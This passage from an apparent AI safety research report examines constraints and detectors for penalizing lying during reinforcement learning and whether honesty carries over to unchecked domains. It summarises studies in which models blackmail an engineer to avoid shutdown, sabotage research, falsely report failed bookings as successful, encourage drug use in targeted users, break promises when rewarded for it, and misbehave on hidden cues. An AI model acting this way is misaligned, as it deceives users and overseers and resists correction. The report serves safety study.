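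Weighting lies by severity is easier. If hiding a failing gearbox counts as 10 and exaggerating the comfort of the seats counts as 1, hiding the gearbox uses ten times as much of the limit, so the model has less reason to do it. But the developer then needs a reliable measure of severity, and a limit on the weighted average can still allow many small lies in place of a few serious ones. A limit on frequency alone treats all violations alike, as Hounie and colleagues point out, so rare ones can be arbitrarily bad. A developer worried about both frequency and severity therefore has to limit both.

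### Limits on the probability of a violation

Entesari and Fazlyab limit how often large violations occur. They fine-tuned three models on ordinary tasks after replacing half the data with harmful examples. In a separate dataset of safe answers to risky prompts, the method allowed at most 5% of the answers to become less likely by more than a set amount. A yes-or-no count gives training no gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth function that never falls below the true count.

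The limit largely preserved the models' earlier behavior, even when it was unsafe. A Llama model gave harmful responses to 79% of test prompts before this fine-tuning, 78% to 79% after fine-tuning with the limit, and 89% to 92% after fine-tuning without it. A limit on the increase in lying would likewise guarantee little if the reference model were already dishonest, because the model could stay that way.

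The limit also reduced how much the models learned. One Qwen model solved 17% of mathematics problems before training, 27% after training with the limit, and 63% after training without it. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that their limit applied only to a fixed set of prepared answers. They suggest applying it to the model's own outputs instead, which is how a limit on flagged outputs works.

### Testing the limit on new outputs

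A flagged rate of 4.9% in one sample is weak evidence that the true flagged rate is below 5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a stricter limit than the real one, then tests whether an upper confidence bound on the constrained quantity stays within the real limit. This method provably keeps the chance of returning an unsafe model below a level the developer chooses. A developer checking 2,000 outputs for deception would need a flagged rate of about 4.2% or less to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

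This guarantee covers sampling error but not lies that the detector misses. To find those, the developer needs people or a trusted model to label new outputs, including some that the detector didn't flag:

true lying rate = flagged rate × share of flagged outputs that are lies + unflagged rate × share of unflagged outputs that are lies

Suppose the detector flags 5% of outputs and reviewers find that 60% of those are lies. They also find 8 lies among 400 unflagged outputs. The estimated lying rate is 3% + 1.9% = 4.9%, which puts the detection rate at 61%, below the 80% the developer assumed. To hold lying to the original 3.8%, the developer has to lower b from 5% to about 4.4%. The true lying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 7%.

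Labeling only the flagged outputs would miss the lies that the detector fails to flag. If reviewers check a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs and find no lies, the developer can be 95% confident that lies make up less than about 1% of unflagged outputs. This estimate holds only if the reviewers can recognize the lies, and the developer has to repeat the audit as the model changes.

### Should the limit be zero?

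One argument for a zero limit is that a low average rate of lying doesn't help a user who is lied to. Another is that any positive limit permits some lies, and training favors those that increase reward the most. A zero limit also spares the developer from deciding how many lies are acceptable.

A large fixed penalty like the one Li and colleagues use comes close to this without an adjustable λ, at least for the lies that are caught. But the spending experiments suggest that strict penalties can reduce task success. Agents generally kept within their budgets best when every attempt that overspent received a reward of −1. However, their success rate within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points below when overspending earned no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made agents hesitate near the limit.

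In practice, an honest model that keeps answering can't meet a limit of zero flags if the detector has any false positives. Du and colleagues note that a zero limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network, and they limit the average instead. Their guarantee wouldn't cover a limit of zero flags either, because it requires a policy with a flag rate strictly below the limit, and a rate can't be negative. Lamb and colleagues add that a strict spending limit still requires a cutoff outside the model. For lying, the equivalent is to block flagged answers before they reach the user, but this doesn't stop lies that the detector misses.

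A developer who wants no lying can set the limit b just above the false-positive rate f, with a margin for sampling error. If f = 2%, the detection rate q is 80% and the margin is two standard errors, then 512 checks give a limit of 3.2%, which permits lying in 1.6% of answers. With 10,000 checks, the limit is 2.3%, which permits lying in about 0.4%.

The other option is to have reviewers remove false alarms before the program counts flags. A limit of zero then applies only to confirmed lies, so an honest model can meet it. In a training run with 150,000 answers and a 2% false-positive rate, reviewers would have to clear about 3,000 honest answers.

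## Does honesty carry over to tasks where lies are never penalized?

A lie detector that works on medical questions may fail on sales chats, so a developer may penalize lies in some domains but not others. The model's honesty in the unchecked domains depends on whether it learns to treat them differently. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

### Two ways to check half of all outputs

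Suppose lying gains 1 point, the detector catches 80% of lies with no false alarms, and the developer can check half of all outputs. They could pick that half at random, or they could check every output in half the domains, such as medicine and law, and nothing in the other half, such as sales and coding. Coverage is 50% either way, so the expected-penalty condition gives the same break-even weight, 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5.

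With random checks, that weight applies to every task. With domain-limited checks, the outcome depends on the model. The table compares a model with a single disposition, which has to lie at the same rate everywhere, to a model that can tell the domains apart. It gives the share of outputs that are lies under each model's best policy, assuming no KL penalty and equally many outputs in checked and unchecked domains.

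| Penalty weight (λ) | Random checks, either model | Domain-limited checks, single disposition | Domain-limited checks, tells domains apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

At a penalty weight of λ = 2, a lie gains 1 point in an unchecked domain and loses 0.6 in a checked one. The average is +0.2, so the single-disposition model lies everywhere. At λ = 3, the loss in checked domains grows to 1.4 and the average falls to −0.2, so it never lies. The model that tells domains apart is honest in checked domains whenever λ is above 1.25, but lies in unchecked domains at every λ.

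Real models probably fall somewhere between these two. As a rough description, suppose that a share m of what a model learns about lying applies to all domains and the rest stays in the domain where it learned it. The net gain from lying in an unchecked domain is then

(1 − m) × 1 + m × (1 − 0.4λ) = 1 − 0.4mλ

Lying there stops paying when λ exceeds 2.5/m, which is 5 if half of the learning is shared and 25 if a tenth is.

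A developer can't simply raise λ to that level, because m can change during training. At λ = 3, a model that is honest everywhere could earn an extra 0.5 points per output by lying only in the unchecked domains, so training favors using any feature of the prompt that helps distinguish unchecked domains from checked ones. That pressure exists only if the unchecked tasks are part of training and lying earns more reward on them. If the model first sees a task after training, it hasn't been taught that lying earns more reward there, so honesty only has to generalize. Most of the encouraging evidence comes from this easier case.

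### Training on health conversations

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behavior learned in one domain spreads to others. They trained two models with the same amount of computation and 95% identical data. For the remaining 5%, one model got more of the standard data, and the other got health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks.

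The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health and significantly worse on one. The average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on conversations from many domains with rewards for the beneficial traits and, as a control, another on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness. The trait rewards significantly improved results on 7 of 10 evaluations and the helpfulness rewards improved none, so exposure to difficult conversations doesn't explain the gains.

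This is good evidence that some of what a model learns about honesty is shared across subjects. It is weaker evidence about the effects of an honesty penalty, because the rewards covered fifteen traits at once and did not come from a lie detector. The improvement on deception was also modest, at about 7 points. The experiment did not set out to reward lying outside health, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive training on tasks that reward lying.

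### Honesty training can transfer well or badly within one domain

The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of domain. In *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about a thousand short dialogues in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They built two datasets from the same questions, one with wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave when they sampled it and the other with the model's own mistakes.

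Chaurasia and colleagues then gave both versions new questions and told them to argue for a given answer and conceal any error. They measured how much more often each model admitted an error when there was one than when there wasn't. The difference was 48 percentage points for the model trained on answers it would never give and 5 points, about the same as with no training, for the model trained on its own mistakes. The first model was also much more likely to reveal a hidden goal when it acted as a tutor with secret instructions, such as to obtain the student's email address.

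But that model had also learned to give wrong answers. On questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. The version with better transfer is therefore useful for auditing a model but unsuitable for release. Most of these results come from a single training run per dataset. The researchers tested two explanations for the difference and found support for neither.

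Better scores on unrelated honesty tests may also have little to do with honesty. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training models on reasoning followed by a final label changed their behavior on questions about Chinese state censorship by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. A developer who tests for transfer therefore needs a control, such as training on false labels or the helpfulness rewards in the OpenAI study.

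### Safety training on chat and behavior with tools

Safety training seems to carry over less easily from conversation to independent action than from one subject to another. In an agentic task, a model acts through software tools, for example by reading files and sending emails. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models used chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. But in fictional agentic tests, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

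These tests measure harmful actions more than lying, but they show what happens when training leaves out a kind of task. Adding examples of good behavior on such tasks helped only modestly by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well, the misbehavior rate fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data.

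Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts, and the model trained on the conversations did better on a broader assessment. So chat training can improve agentic behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since misbehavior was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

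Training on a narrow set of tasks can also give a developer false confidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on those scenarios.

One of their changes was to add descriptions of software tools to the chat environments used for reinforcement learning and make the instructions more varied. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for it. Misbehavior on agentic tasks still fell substantially. Part of the gap between chat and agentic tasks therefore seems to come from what the prompt looks like, and a developer can narrow it without building a grader for every agentic task.

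### Bad behavior that returns with the right cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to behave well in one context and still misbehave in another. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which makes models misbehave in many unrelated situations. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they misbehaved again when a prompt contained cues from coding, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

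Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar result. With 20% insecure code and 80% good chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for a Python string. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, recipes contained poison only if they contained fish. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

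These models learned by imitating examples, with no reward or penalty, so the rates don't predict what a lie penalty would do. But the data have the same structure as domain-limited checks, with good behavior in one context and bad behavior in another. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found context-dependent misbehavior in a safety-trained model in 2025. That model had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and it still misbehaved in agentic tasks after safety training on chat.

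### Training that rewards lies to some users

An older experiment includes the incentive that the health study lacks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down user ratings. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

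In a therapy setting, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is close to the theoretical model that tells domains apart, except that the therapy model distinguished between users.

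Adding safety data from other sources did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues conclude that such training can make a harmful model look safer.

The researchers also tried removing conversations that another language model judged harmful. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning their travel plans.

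The model was small by current standards, and the simulated users were much easier to exploit than most real ones. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to a domain where deception is rewarded and never checked, and good behavior elsewhere in the training data did not prevent deception there.

### What happens when a model believes that honesty is rewarded

A model may also be honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, and its behavior would then depend on where it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested this by changing what models believed about their grader.

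They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what leadership wanted, so that the model would not simply imitate an AI behaving in a certain way.

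Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted file-editing tool. It could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 9% case, the documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late version kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even against the developer's supposed wishes. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

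The differences between the copies are more informative than the rates themselves, because in the early version both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest.

A broader test used harmless preferences about code, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models became more likely during training to follow the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, leadership or the law. Their preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others, so the tendency probably varies by task.

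None of these models was trained with an honesty penalty, but the results suggest that such a penalty could generalize in two ways. A model might learn that graders reward honesty and be honest everywhere, including in domains the developer never checks, or it might learn only that graders reward honesty in medicine and be honest only there. Continuing to reward lies about cars during training gives the model evidence for the narrower rule.

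Some evidence suggests that honesty carries over less well when a model is more aware of being graded. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against scheming, including covert actions, and tested them on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues, several of whom worked on that project, report preliminary evidence that the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

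### Which explanation fits the evidence?

A disposition toward honesty that is shared across tasks best explains the results of the health experiment. The model improved on coding and deception tests that looked nothing like its health conversations, and it is hard to see how recognizing a health grader would help on those tests. However, the OpenAI study can't rule out that the model learned a general belief that graders prefer honesty, which would produce the same scores because every evaluation has a grader.

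Differences between tasks better explain the Claude 4 results. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had taught the models to misbehave, but alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. They concluded that safety training had left out agentic situations. Adding irrelevant tool descriptions would be unlikely to help if the models had misbehaved because they knew nobody was grading them.

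*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also points to the type of task, reporting that misalignment learned from a narrow dataset spread more evenly across subjects than across types of task, such as tutoring and critique. It usually spread most when training and test used the same type of task. Later training on good behavior reduced misalignment across many task types, including ones it hadn't covered, which fits the health result.

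Models' ability to recognize when they are being graded is probably a smaller factor in ordinary models today, but the o3 results suggest it will matter more as reinforcement learning continues. It is also the hardest factor to rule out, because a model that is honest only when it expects a check will do well on every honesty test it recognizes. One way to test for it is to compare how a model behaves under different beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

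These explanations can all be true of one model. The shared part of learning, m in the earlier calculation, seems to be well above zero for new subjects and lower for new types of task. It may fall toward zero when training rewards lying in a context the model can recognize, as it did for the 2% of users.

### Which domains should a developer check?

The evidence favors checking a random share of outputs in every domain over checking every output in a few domains. Random checks work even if the model can distinguish between domains, so the developer doesn't have to guess how far honesty will carry over to unchecked domains.

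The share of outputs checked can vary by domain. If lying gains 1.5 points in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half, checking 50% of outputs in both requires a penalty weight of 3.75 to stop all lying. Checking 75% in the first half and 25% in the second takes the same number of checks but requires a weight of 2.5. In general, the required weight is lowest when the share checked in each domain is proportional to G / (q − f), as long as no domain needs more than 100%.

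If a developer can't check every kind of task, the checked tasks should vary more in type than in subject. Checking chat, tool use and long agentic tasks in two subjects is probably better than checking only chat in six. The developer should also give checked and unchecked tasks the same formatting, system instructions and tool descriptions where possible, so the model has fewer cues to tell them apart. The checked tasks also need to include some on which the model sometimes lies.

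A detector may not work in every domain. Moving detectors between datasets causes problems, and *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned detectors barely outperformed simply prompting a model on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Human reviewers could check a small random sample instead, but such rare checks need a heavy penalty to deter lying, and GRPO's normalization can cancel much of that penalty.

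Developers can leave a domain out of reinforcement learning if its reward favors lying and they can't check the domain adequately. The model may then become less capable in that domain, but training no longer teaches it to lie there, and honesty learned elsewhere is more likely to carry over.

The developer should keep at least one domain and one type of task out of honesty training to measure transfer. Tests on them should include the formatting and other cues of any training tasks that had no checks, because the models in the insecure-code experiments looked safe until such cues appeared.
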